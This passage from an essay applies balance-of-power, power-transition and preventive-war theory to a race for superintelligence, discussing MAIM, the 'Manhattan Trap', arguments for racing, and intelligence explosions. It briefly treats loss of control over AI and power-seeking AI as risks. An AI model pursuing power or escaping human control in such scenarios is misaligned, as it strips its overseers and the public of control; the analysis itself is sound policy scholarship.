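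Whether using a chokepoint makes sense depends on what its owner needs the delay for. If China needs until 2030 to replace EUV machines, the controls are very useful to a country that expects the decisive period in AI to come before then. They are much less useful if that period comes in the late 2030s, when the United States might face a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs anything from America's allies.

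## Why states balance against a leader or accept its dominance

When Britain controlled Bengal's saltpetre, and later when the United States and its allies controlled advanced chips, other countries mostly looked for substitutes on their own and rarely joined forces against those in control. International relations scholars disagree about whether such restraint is normal. Some expect any state that pulls far ahead to provoke resistance, while others think a large enough lead discourages it.

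Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, says a state can balance against a stronger one by building up its own strength (internal balancing) or by forming alliances (external balancing). The opposite of balancing is bandwagoning, or joining the stronger side. A state can also do nothing and hope that others will resist the stronger state.

### Power, threat and margin

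The best known theory of balancing comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz assumes that states want to survive and that no world government will protect them. A leader that is friendly now may be hostile in ten years, so other states have reason to fear its power whatever its stated aims. He expects them to copy the leader's most successful methods and to ally with one another. Waltz later summarized the pattern in international politics as "success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller, *Bandwagoning for Profit*, 1994).

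A state that stayed far ahead for generations without meeting serious opposition would count against Waltz's theory. He set no deadline, so how many generations it would take is unclear. In 2000 he still expected a new balance to form against the United States, but said his theory could not predict how long that would take.

Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), argues that states balance against threats. How threatening a state is depends on its power, how close it is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. Walt examined 36 alliances formed in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found far more balancing than bandwagoning. His theory also explains why most rich countries sided with the United States after 1945, although it was stronger than the Soviet Union. The Red Army was nearer and looked more dangerous. A coalition against a distant,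 apparently harmless leader would be evidence against the theory if its members also faced an aggressive neighbour. But scholars often judge intentions after seeing whom a state's neighbours allied against, which makes the theory easier to confirm than it should be.

*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued, contrary to Waltz, that unipolarity, a system with only one great power, is both durable and peaceful. No single rival can match a leader so far ahead. A coalition might, but its members distrust one another and each would like the rest to pay. When the leader is across an ocean, a state that arms to catch up will frighten its neighbours long before it succeeds. Wohlforth thought the main danger to American dominance was that the United States might withdraw from world affairs.

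Campbell's undergraduate thesis, *Revisionist Economic Prebalancers and Status Quo Bandwagoners* (2014), describes a "unipolar threshold" beyond which a leader's power dissuades other states from balancing against it. A strong coalition against a leader that was still far ahead would count against the idea. But a defender could always say that the leader had not quite reached the threshold, so the theory is useful only if someone specifies the threshold in advance.

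Waltz and Wohlforth could each be right about a different stage of a state's lead. Resistance would grow as the state pulled ahead and fall once rivals decided they could not win, so the leader would face the most danger while it was still pulling ahead.

Schweller argues that states often join the stronger side for profit, not only out of fear. Italy had little to fear from France in June 1940, but it entered the war once Germany had nearly won, hoping for a share of the spoils. A country with a large technological lead could offer such rewards to states that do not particularly like it.

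### Dominance as a source of order

Robert Gilpin and A. F. K. Organski assume that one dominant state usually sets the rules, so they do not treat dominance as an accident that other states will correct. Both see the danger of war as greatest when the leader is in decline.

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Gilpin assumes that a state tries to change the international system when it expects to gain more than it loses. A rising state expands until further expansion would bring no net gain. The cost of defending its position then tends to grow faster than its income, partly because its technology and methods spread to other states. As those states catch up, the rules still favour the old leader even though power has shifted, and a major war often decides who sets the rules next.

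Organski's power-transition theory, from *World Politics* (1958), puts more weight on industrialisation. Countries industrialise at different times, and a populous latecomer can overtake the leader without conquering anyone. Organski expects war when a challenger that dislikes the existing order becomes about as powerful as the leader. If the leader is far ahead, challengers know they would lose, and the leader has little need to fight. This contradicts the common belief that a balance of power keeps the peace.

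Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980), using relations between the strongest powers from 1860 to 1975. They found war in five of the ten cases in which one rival was overtaking the other, and in none of the other ten. The sample is small, and the same countries appear repeatedly.

A major war against a leader that was far ahead, or a series of peaceful transitions, would count against both Gilpin and Organski. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war. Power-transition theorists explain this by saying that the Americans were satisfied with the British order. That seems largely true, but the theory needs a way to measure satisfaction before the transition happens.

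### Armies and navies

Jack Levy and William Thompson have done some of the most thorough statistical work on balancing. They identified Europe's leading land powers and the world's leading sea powers over about five centuries, and compared each leader's share of military strength with the alliances the other great powers made.

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, summarise their earlier finding that great powers systematically balanced against land powers close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. In a 2005 test, they put the dividing line at about a third of the great powers' total military capabilities. This only partly supports Waltz, since being the strongest land power was not enough to provoke a coalition.

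The results at sea were almost the reverse. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) found that when naval power was more concentrated, coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller. Great powers were also more likely to ally with the leading sea power than against it.

Levy and Thompson explain that a large army, unlike a navy, can cross a border, occupy territory and replace a government. Leading sea powers have usually had smaller armies and wanted access to markets more than territory in Europe. Other great powers resented unfair trade terms, but much less than they feared invasion. Britain could also be a useful ally against a nearer enemy.

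A sea power may benefit other countries, too. About 90 percent of traded goods by weight travel by sea, according to *By Land or by Sea* (2025), an article on continental and maritime powers. A leader that keeps the sea lanes open helps most trading states, including many that dislike it.

It is difficult to tell which of these differences matters most because they usually occur together. Britain and the United States were both separated from the other main powers by water, both made money from trade, and neither tried to annex continental Europe. Japan in the 1930s is an exception because it was an island country with a large army that was conquering China. The United States, Britain and the Dutch government in exile responded with embargoes. This hints that a state's intentions and army matter more to other states than whether it is an island, but only weakly, because Japan was not the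 leading sea power.

Weaker states also experienced sea power very differently. The East India Company took over Bengal, and the British navy forced China to open its ports. Levy and Thompson's argument is about how great powers treat one another, so it gives a small country little reason to feel safe from a technological leader.

Great powers did sometimes oppose the leading navy. France and Spain fought Britain during the American War of Independence, while Russia organised neutral states to resist British searches of their ships. Janzekovic's 2024 dissertation on the early modern period shows that people at the time measured sea power and applied the idea of a balance to it. These cases do not refute Levy and Thompson, who claim only that such balancing was less common at sea. A more serious limitation is that they count alliances, and so miss Germany's naval build-up before 1914, which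 was a major effort to offset British sea power.

Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) criticize scholars of international relations for tending to treat all military capabilities as interchangeable. The difference between armies and navies suggests this criticism is right. Other states' responses to a technological lead should depend heavily on whether the technology lets its owner disarm and occupy them or mainly lets it sell them goods.

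### Balance and hegemony outside modern Europe

Most evidence for balance-of-power theory comes from Europe after 1500, where no state dominated the continent for long. Europe might be unusual, however. In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and eight colleagues compared eight case studies of international systems over more than 2,000 years, including ancient China, India and the Near East. They found that balancing often failed and that systems showed no general tendency towards balance.

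Seven large states competed in China during the later Warring States period. Qin was the strongest, and the other six had strong reason to unite against it. They formed several coalitions, but Qin broke these up with bribes, threats and separate deals, and some members preferred to take land from one another. Qin conquered all six between 230 and 221 BCE. Qi, the last to fall, had stayed out of the fighting while Qin defeated the others.

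The Greeks did better against Persia, even though most of their hundreds of city-states stayed neutral or sided with the Persians. A monument to the victory of 479 BCE names 31 states that fought Persia.

Wohlforth and colleagues attribute the outcomes largely to two factors that have little to do with the balance itself. One is the difficulty of getting threatened states to act together, and the other is whether a conqueror can govern and tax what it has taken. Conquests that use more resources than they yield don't add to a conqueror's strength. Qin registered and conscripted its population and ruled through officials, so each conquest helped with the next. Wohlforth and colleagues also found that dominance was easier to maintain when no new powers could enter from outside. A single global system has no outside powers.

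Eight cases are enough to refute the claim that balancing always works, but they cannot show how often it fails, particularly when historians have better records for empires that succeeded. Daniel Nexon reviewed the debate in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and concluded that scholars might be able to save a "weak" version of balance-of-power theory. He suggested treating balancing as something to explain rather than assume.

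### The missing coalition against the United States

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States became the only superpower. By 2006 it accounted for 46 percent of the world's military spending, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Yet no great-power alliance formed against it. NATO, the alliance it leads, grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024.

In 1993, Layne predicted that new great powers would balance against the United States by about 2010. He later conceded that predictions of early balancing had been wrong. He argued that scholars had defined balancing too narrowly and should also consider milder forms of resistance.

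Soft balancing is the use of diplomacy and institutions to make the leader's policies harder to carry out. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, France, Germany and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory. The invasion still went ahead. In economic prebalancing, a state concentrates on catching up in wealth and technology before it seeks military parity. Layne also describes leash-slipping, in which states that do not fear an attack build up their own forces so they can act independently of the leader.

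Britain's decision to build its own atomic bomb looks like an early case of leash-slipping, and the French government's turn to Mistral after the United States suspended access to Fable 5 looks like another. But if almost any act of independence counts as balancing, the prediction that states will balance is of little use. Prebalancing is especially hard to identify, because a country that only wanted to become rich would behave in much the same way.

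China has since become a more conventional rival. SIPRI estimates that China spent $314 billion on its military in 2024, second only to the United States, which spent $997 billion. Adjusted for price differences, China's economy overtook the American one in the mid-2010s, but it remains smaller at market exchange rates. China and Russia cooperate closely but have no mutual defense treaty.

This gives each theory some support. Waltz can say that balancing was merely late. Walt can point out that American allies live near China or Russia and fear them more than they fear the United States. Wohlforth was right that no coalition would form soon, but he now seems to have overestimated how long the American lead would last. Nuno Monteiro's *Unrest Assured* quotes his 1999 forecast that no state would be in a position to challenge the United States in any underlying element of power "for many decades",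 though China was able to challenge it economically in less than two decades.

Monteiro also disputes that unipolarity is peaceful. He notes that the United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years after the Cold War ended, mostly against minor powers.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Theories of balancing take the leader's advantage as given, but scholars disagree about how technology produces it. In the leading-sector account, a country rises when its companies dominate the fastest-growing new industries. These companies earn monopoly profits until others catch up, and the country can use this wealth to pay for military power. George Modelski and William Thompson developed the theory most fully in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). Their standard examples are British cotton and iron and, later, American steel, electrical goods and cars.

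Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that this account puts too much weight on who invents a technology and profits from it first. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or computers, which can improve work in almost every industry. Their gains arrive over decades, as ordinary companies learn to use them. A country therefore benefits most if it spreads the technology widely, even if it did not invent it. Ding thinks this depends on training many competent engineers, and on common standards and close links between universities and industry.

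Ding compares the two theories in three periods. In the first, from 1780 to 1840, Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands. He attributes this less to profits from cotton than to the spread of iron machinery through many industries. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machines.

The second case runs from 1870 to 1914, when the United States became the leading economy. Germany dominated the most advanced part of the chemical industry and made more than four-fifths of the world's synthetic dyes. If the leading-sector theory were right, this should have brought Germany closer to economic leadership than it did. Ding argues that the decisive technology was machine tools, which let manufacturers produce interchangeable parts, and that American companies adopted them in far more industries. American universities also trained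 more mechanical engineers.

Ding's third case is Japan's challenge to the United States between 1960 and 2000. By 1988 Japanese companies sold about half of the world's semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake their country, but it never did. In Ding's view, the United States stayed ahead because its businesses made better use of computers and its universities trained many more software engineers.

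Japan is weaker evidence for Ding's theory than it first appears, because its property and stock markets crashed in the early 1990s and damaged its economy for reasons that had little to do with computer use. A supporter of the leading-sector theory could add that American companies dominated microprocessors and packaged software, which were also leading sectors. The German case separates the theories better, because Germany led in chemistry and the United States still moved further ahead. In all three cases, Ding knew in hindsight which technologies mattered.

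If Ding is right, a single project that develops a new technology first has done only the earlier and perhaps smaller part of the work. The economist Paul David found in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied only about half the mechanical power in American factories by 1919, nearly four decades after the first commercial power stations opened. Ding has argued that China is much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. He calculated that China's average rank on a global innovation index was about 14th for innovation indicators and 47th for diffusion indicators.

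Ding's theory, however, is about long-run economic growth. The atomic bomb mattered before it affected productivity, and an AI system that could disable an opponent's defences might too. Armed forces might not be able to adopt such a system quickly, because of the organisational problem that Horowitz describes.

### A lead that is fast, hard to observe and possibly permanent

The theories make different predictions about an AI project that pulls ahead quickly, and each relies on an assumption that might not hold if progress is very fast.

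| Theory | Prediction | Assumption about time |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of power (Waltz) | Rivals arm, copy and ally, even against a friendly leader | They survive long enough to try again if the first attempt fails |
| Balance of threat (Walt) | Rivals resist if the system looks useful for attack and the leader looks aggressive | They can judge capabilities and intentions before the leader acts |
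| Unipolarity (Wohlforth) | Rivals resist little once the lead is wide | The leader gets past the dangerous middle stage |
| Hegemony and power transition (Gilpin, Organski) | The leader sets the rules until others catch up | Technology spreads and growth rates change |
| Leading sectors (Modelski and Thompson) | Early profits pay for military and economic power | Profits last long enough to invest |
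| Diffusion (Ding) | The country that uses AI most widely gains most | People and companies need decades to adapt |

Rivals can balance against a leader only if they act before it becomes too strong. Suppose that together they are as strong as the leader at first, and that they give up once it is four times as strong. If its relative strength doubles every ten years, they have 20 years to respond. If it doubles every six months, they have one year. After losing a war to Prussia and its German allies in 1871, France took 23 years to conclude an alliance with Russia. Western governments took four years after the Second World War to create NATO. A coalition that takes years to negotiate would be of little use if the rivals had only one year. The six-month figure is only an illustration, however, because national strength will probably grow much more slowly than scores on AI tests.

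It will also be hard to know who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise. They think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case rivals could miss their chance to respond. Governments can also overestimate a rival's lead. In the late 1950s many American officials believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States built hundreds of its own, although by 1961 the Soviet Union had only a handful in service. Rivals could similarly mobilise against an AI lead that does not exist.

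According to Walt's theory, a government that wants other states to accept its lead should show that its systems are poor at attack, and share their benefits. Secrecy about what the systems can do makes it harder to reassure other states in this way. A promise to use AI only for defence would also be difficult to verify, because the same model can find software flaws to repair or exploit.

Great powers tolerated British and American naval dominance partly because a navy could not overrun them. With AI, distance might no longer reassure rivals. A country that could use AI to destroy or disable a rival's forces from across an ocean would be as threatening as one with a large army on the rival's border, though nuclear weapons might still protect the rival. A leader whose AI mainly made goods and services cheaper would seem less threatening, as sea powers did, and other states might well choose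 to trade with it.

If a lead might be permanent, states risk much more by waiting. That strengthens the case for balancing early and for preventive action against the leader's project, but it also gives some states a reason to make a deal while they still have chips, minerals or military bases to offer. Smaller states would probably be the first to make a deal, since they can contribute least to a coalition and have the most to fear from being the last to settle.

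Past submission to a leader was often temporary. In 1812 Prussia and Austria, which Napoleon had defeated, supplied troops for his invasion of Russia. Prussia changed sides within months of the invasion's failure, and Austria followed in August 1813. They could do this because they still had their own governments and armies, and because Napoleon had lost most of his army. Gilpin's account depends on every leader eventually weakening, through rising costs if not through defeat. An AI system that made it cheap to govern and police other countries would remove one of the main causes of decline he describes.

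## Stopping a rival's project before it succeeds

A technology project can provoke an attack years before it produces anything, because a rival may lose the chance to stop it once it succeeds. Until then, the project adds nothing to its owner's strength. Governments have therefore sometimes considered preventive action, which means using force or sabotage now to keep a rival from becoming stronger later. This differs from pre-emption, in which a state acts because it thinks an enemy is about to attack.

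War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments in conflict over such a project should both do better by dividing whatever is in dispute roughly as a war would have divided it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach such a deal. The first is that each knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to lie about them. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war, but one will later have reason to break it and nobody can make that side keep its word. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that both problems, especially the second, make war more likely as a state approaches superintelligence.

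### The commitment problem

In Fearon's model, state A is growing stronger and state B is not. In each period A proposes how to divide the thing in dispute, and B either accepts or fights. The winner of a war decides the division from then on.

A two-year example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. Suppose the prize is worth 100 each year and a war reduces each side's payoff by 10. A has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 percent chance next year.

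If B fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of keeping 200, so it can expect 140 minus the war's cost of 10, or 130. If B waits, A can give it at most 100 this year. Next year A will offer nothing and B will accept, because a 10 percent chance of winning 100 would only just cover the cost of a war. Waiting therefore brings B at most 100, which is less than 130, so B attacks.

The war leaves both sides worse off than a deal in which B receives 70 each year. A can expect only 50 from the war, while the deal would give A 60 and B 140 in total. But A cannot commit to handing over 70 next year, when B will no longer be able to punish it for refusing.

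B would not attack if A's chance of winning rose only to 50 percent, because B could then expect up to 140 by waiting. B also would not attack if a war reduced its payoff by more than 40.

Fearon's full version has no last year. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be A's chances of winning now and later, and let *c* be the cost of war to B, measured in years' worth of the prize. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value B puts on next year relative to this one. B attacks if

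*δp₂ − p₁ > c*(1 − *δ*)².

This holds as long as war would do B so little damage that A still has to offer it something later. If the damage would be greater, A can demand everything, and B compares a war worth (1 − *p₁*)/(1 − *δ*) − *c* with one last year of the prize. With the chances from the example and *δ* at 0.9, B attacks unless the war would do it damage worth more than six years of the prize. In the two-year example, damage worth less than half a year of the prize was enough to deter it. A state should be willing to suffer more to prevent a loss that would last longer.

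A state may attack a rival even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack first. Fearon stresses that a declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept later. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army. Even without attacking Germany, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its interests clashed with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary.

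The rising state may be able to avoid war by giving away some of its new strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, and a leader in AI might share its systems or chips. Slow growth also helps, because the rival's loss each year is then small enough to compensate. Powell (2006) finds that the same basic mechanism underlies Fearon's different commitment problems, including those behind preventive and pre-emptive attacks.

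### When the project is hidden

In Fearon's model, A's growth simply happens, but a state chooses whether to start a bomb programme. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro show that this choice can make war less likely. If B would see A's decision to build and would attack in response, A has no reason to start, and there is no war.

If state A can build a weapon in secret, it may hope to finish before state B can stop it. B knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a project exists. Debs and Monteiro use the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, where the invaders found no active nuclear weapons programme.

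Uncertainty can also make war less likely. According to *Peaceful Uncertainty*, models that assume states foresee changes in power predict too many wars, because real governments have to estimate those changes from past and present capabilities. The effect depends on what a government is uncertain about. One that suspects a hidden project may strike too early, while one that can see the project but doubts it will achieve much may wait.

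### Talk of war against the Soviet Union

Several prominent people wanted to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, or from building many more after its first test in 1949. General Groves of the Manhattan Project wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, and to carry out the threat if necessary. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) finds that preventive-war thinking was surprisingly common in official circles in the early 1950s.

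The Truman administration rejected preventive war. NSC 68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, argued that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It also argued, as the Harmon committee had, that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet government capitulate. That August the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned him. Days later the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who ran its war college, for telling a newspaper that he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week. American intelligence knew little about where those sites were.

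Eisenhower returned to the idea in September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union first tested a bomb with fusion fuel. He wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations required the United States to start a war at the best available moment. By early 1955 official policy ruled out such a war.

Fearon's model can explain this restraint by the likely losses from war, which included Western Europe. The moral objection fits the model less well. An analyst can count it as another loss, but then almost any decision not to attack would confirm the model.

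### American plans against China's bomb, 1963–1964

China was a more tempting target, because it had no atomic weapons and had fallen out with its Soviet ally. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options including sabotage, a blockade and air attacks, one of them with a nuclear weapon. In July President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy at the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington to discuss commando raids. Kennedy doubted that several hundred men could reach China's distant nuclear plants by air.

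A State Department study of April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify an attack that would do great political damage or carry high military risks. In September President Johnson and his senior advisers decided to let China test a bomb rather than attack without provocation. China tested one on 16 October.

An attack might not have hit the right plant. American analysts believed that a site at Baotou was producing plutonium for China's first bomb, but the bomb used uranium-235 from another plant, at Lanzhou.

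In the model's terms, Johnson's advisers expected *p₂* to be only slightly larger than *p₁*. They were largely right. China's arsenal grew slowly, and in 1972 President Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations. If the advisers had believed that China's first bomb would let it disarm the United States, they might have supported stopping the project despite the same drawbacks.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

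On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed and destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. The reactor, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, had not yet started operating, but Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned it, and the United States briefly held back aircraft it had promised to Israel.

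Israel had much less to lose from a strike than the United States had in 1950 or 1964, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran. Israel also had a deadline, since it wanted to strike before the reactor contained much radioactive material.

Israel's 1981 air raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq never replaced it. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack increased the risk of an Iraqi bomb. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting, without a clear plan, towards the ability to make a weapon. The reactor would have been hard to use for making plutonium in secret, because international inspectors and French engineers would have been watching. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a larger and entirely secret programme to enrich uranium, and released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it. The number of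 scientists grew from about 400 to 7,000, according to a frequently quoted estimate.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been separating uranium electromagnetically, one of the methods the Manhattan Project used at Oak Ridge. Foreign intelligence services had missed much of this work. The war and the inspections ended the programme, which might otherwise have produced a bomb within a few years.

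Defenders of the raid can argue that Iraq might have had plutonium by 1990, when it invaded Kuwait, and that nobody knows what Saddam would have done with an intact reactor. The raid may well have delayed Iraq's work on plutonium. But it also led Iraq to replace a project that inspectors could visit with one they did not know about, the situation Debs and Monteiro consider most dangerous.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

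In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to treat a rival's bid for superintelligence much as Israel treated Iraq's Osirak reactor. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds, and this threat should deter it from trying.

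Rivals would have reason to stop the project because its owner could dictate to them if it succeeded, and they would also be in danger if the owner lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and escalates through covert interference, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to hostilities that go beyond AI. They believe the AI superpowers are already in this position, whether or not their governments have noticed.

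The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack. But a state with a nuclear deterrent threatens to retaliate after an obvious event, while a state practising MAIM has to act before anything has happened, based on its own judgement of what a rival is about to achieve. MAIM can deter only if rivals can detect a dangerous project, damage it badly enough to matter, and do so without starting a larger war.

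A state can easily find a rival's largest data centres, because they show up on satellite images and use enormous amounts of electricity. Telling what the computers are doing is much harder, since a data centre that trains a new model can look like one that answers customers' questions. There is also no obvious moment to strike, because AI improves in many steps, each of which may seem too small to justify an attack.

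Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI companies are poorly protected against spies. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a way to demand inspections. AI systems might one day carry out these inspections and report only whether a site was building a dangerous new model, though they admit that this is speculative. The most useful warning sign they offer is fully automated AI research, which rivals would have to detect inside a company's ordinary research operation, possibly within weeks.

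The argument that projects are easy to damage applies better to buildings than to knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues say that no one can now defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could interfere during construction, and insiders and hackers would remain a danger afterwards. But an attack that destroyed a data centre would leave the researchers' knowledge intact, and probably copies of the model too. The owner might move the work to other sites. The leading American companies use many data centres, whereas Osirak was a single reactor that Iraq could not replace.

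Hendrycks and colleagues respond that rivals can also threaten things unrelated to AI. Such a threat might work, but it would not depend on the project being vulnerable. It would be ordinary coercion between great powers, with all its usual dangers.

Escalation is the hardest problem, because the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either would go to war to stop the other from doing something that looked harmless, and they are unsure whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. Some responses to MAIM have equally sceptical titles, such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). But Rendall and colleagues also worry that a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. They also worry that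 an AI race could make the dispute over Taiwan, which China claims, more dangerous because of the island's chip factories.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep sabotage from turning into war by agreeing on what each step of the escalation ladder means and building data centres away from cities. They also want better means of covert interference so that states don't have to use missiles. These proposals partly conflict. Deterrence requires rivals to know what will happen to them, but a state that reveals how it would interfere helps its rival prevent it. Interference that looks like an accident is less likely to cause a war, but the victim doesn't learn what it risks by continuing.

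MAIM therefore seems more plausible as a source of delay than as a stable arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff would push states towards inspections and an agreed way to develop more capable AI, rather than last for decades. Whether it does depends partly on the most nervous government, because in their account a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival considers its project an unacceptable risk.

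### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the danger of attack as part of a broader case against racing to superintelligence. They accept, as advocates of a race usually do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. But they argue that anyone who believes both claims should not want a race.

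If China's leaders believe that an American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, they have strong reason to attack the project or steal from it. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons they might not. China might not understand what is at stake, but then the United States has no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project this large. Or China might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is close and the United States has no spare time for safety.

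Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. Only very rapid progress could carry a project so far ahead of every other country and AI system, and such progress would leave little time to learn how to control the result. If people did keep control, the few in charge of the project would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American victory could then end American democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

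The argument depends on the payoffs the two countries face. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe, but reject, the view of racing's advocates that the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.

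Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government then does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so monitoring could be far from perfect and still give it enough confidence to do so.

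The two games differ in whether winning alone is better than having no race. If racing in the prisoner's dilemma above had more than a 25 percent chance of ending in a disaster worth 0, racing alone would be worth less than 3, and the game would become a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the 25 percent is not an estimate. But the example shows a gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument, because they take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, and that likelihood could determine which game is being played.

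They also think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

### The triple risk and the case for a lead

In 2026, Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about racing. The three risks in their title are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. Supporters of racing already accept the first risk and may think that holding back would only increase it. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, and that most talk of a race comes from the United States. If the United States acts on that talk, it could prompt China to start racing.

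On loss of control, they note that 40 percent of the researchers in the 2023 survey of AI experts saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. A race would take time and money away from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. They suggest that the United States share what it learns about making AI safe, even without a treaty. During the Cold War, it similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

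Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should race, treats the safety concern as a reason to do so. In a passage Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If the United States is well ahead when AI begins to improve itself, it can slow down and use part of its lead to work on safety, but if it is level with China, neither country can risk stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make another point that advocates of racing could use. Safety researchers may learn most from the newest systems and may need those systems' help, so slowing everyone down might slow safety research too.

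This is a serious argument, because holding back makes nobody safer if a less careful rival carries on. Rendall and colleagues answer that Aschenbrenner does not explain how the United States would get so far ahead without provoking an attack, or how it would then make China accept its terms. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety. By most current measurements the lead is several months, which would leave little time for safety work, and a government that believed the first to finish would rule the world would find it hard to give up any of that time.

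Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a much lower probability is enough. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. But the example leaves out the risk that China would attack first. Holding back would be safer if building added more than 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophic war, or if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 percent.

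## How automated research could lengthen or shorten a lead

America's lead of several months in AI is shorter than most leads in military technology, but its value depends on how much progress a developer makes in a month. If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, a few months could bring as much progress as several years do now. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that this would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind and make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

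### From months to multiples

An intelligence explosion would be a loop in which each generation of AI systems speeds up work on the next. The loop is short for software because a developer can use an improved system to develop its successor almost at once. Better chips could also contribute to this loop, but chip factories take years to build, so most of the debate is about improving software on a fixed stock of chips.

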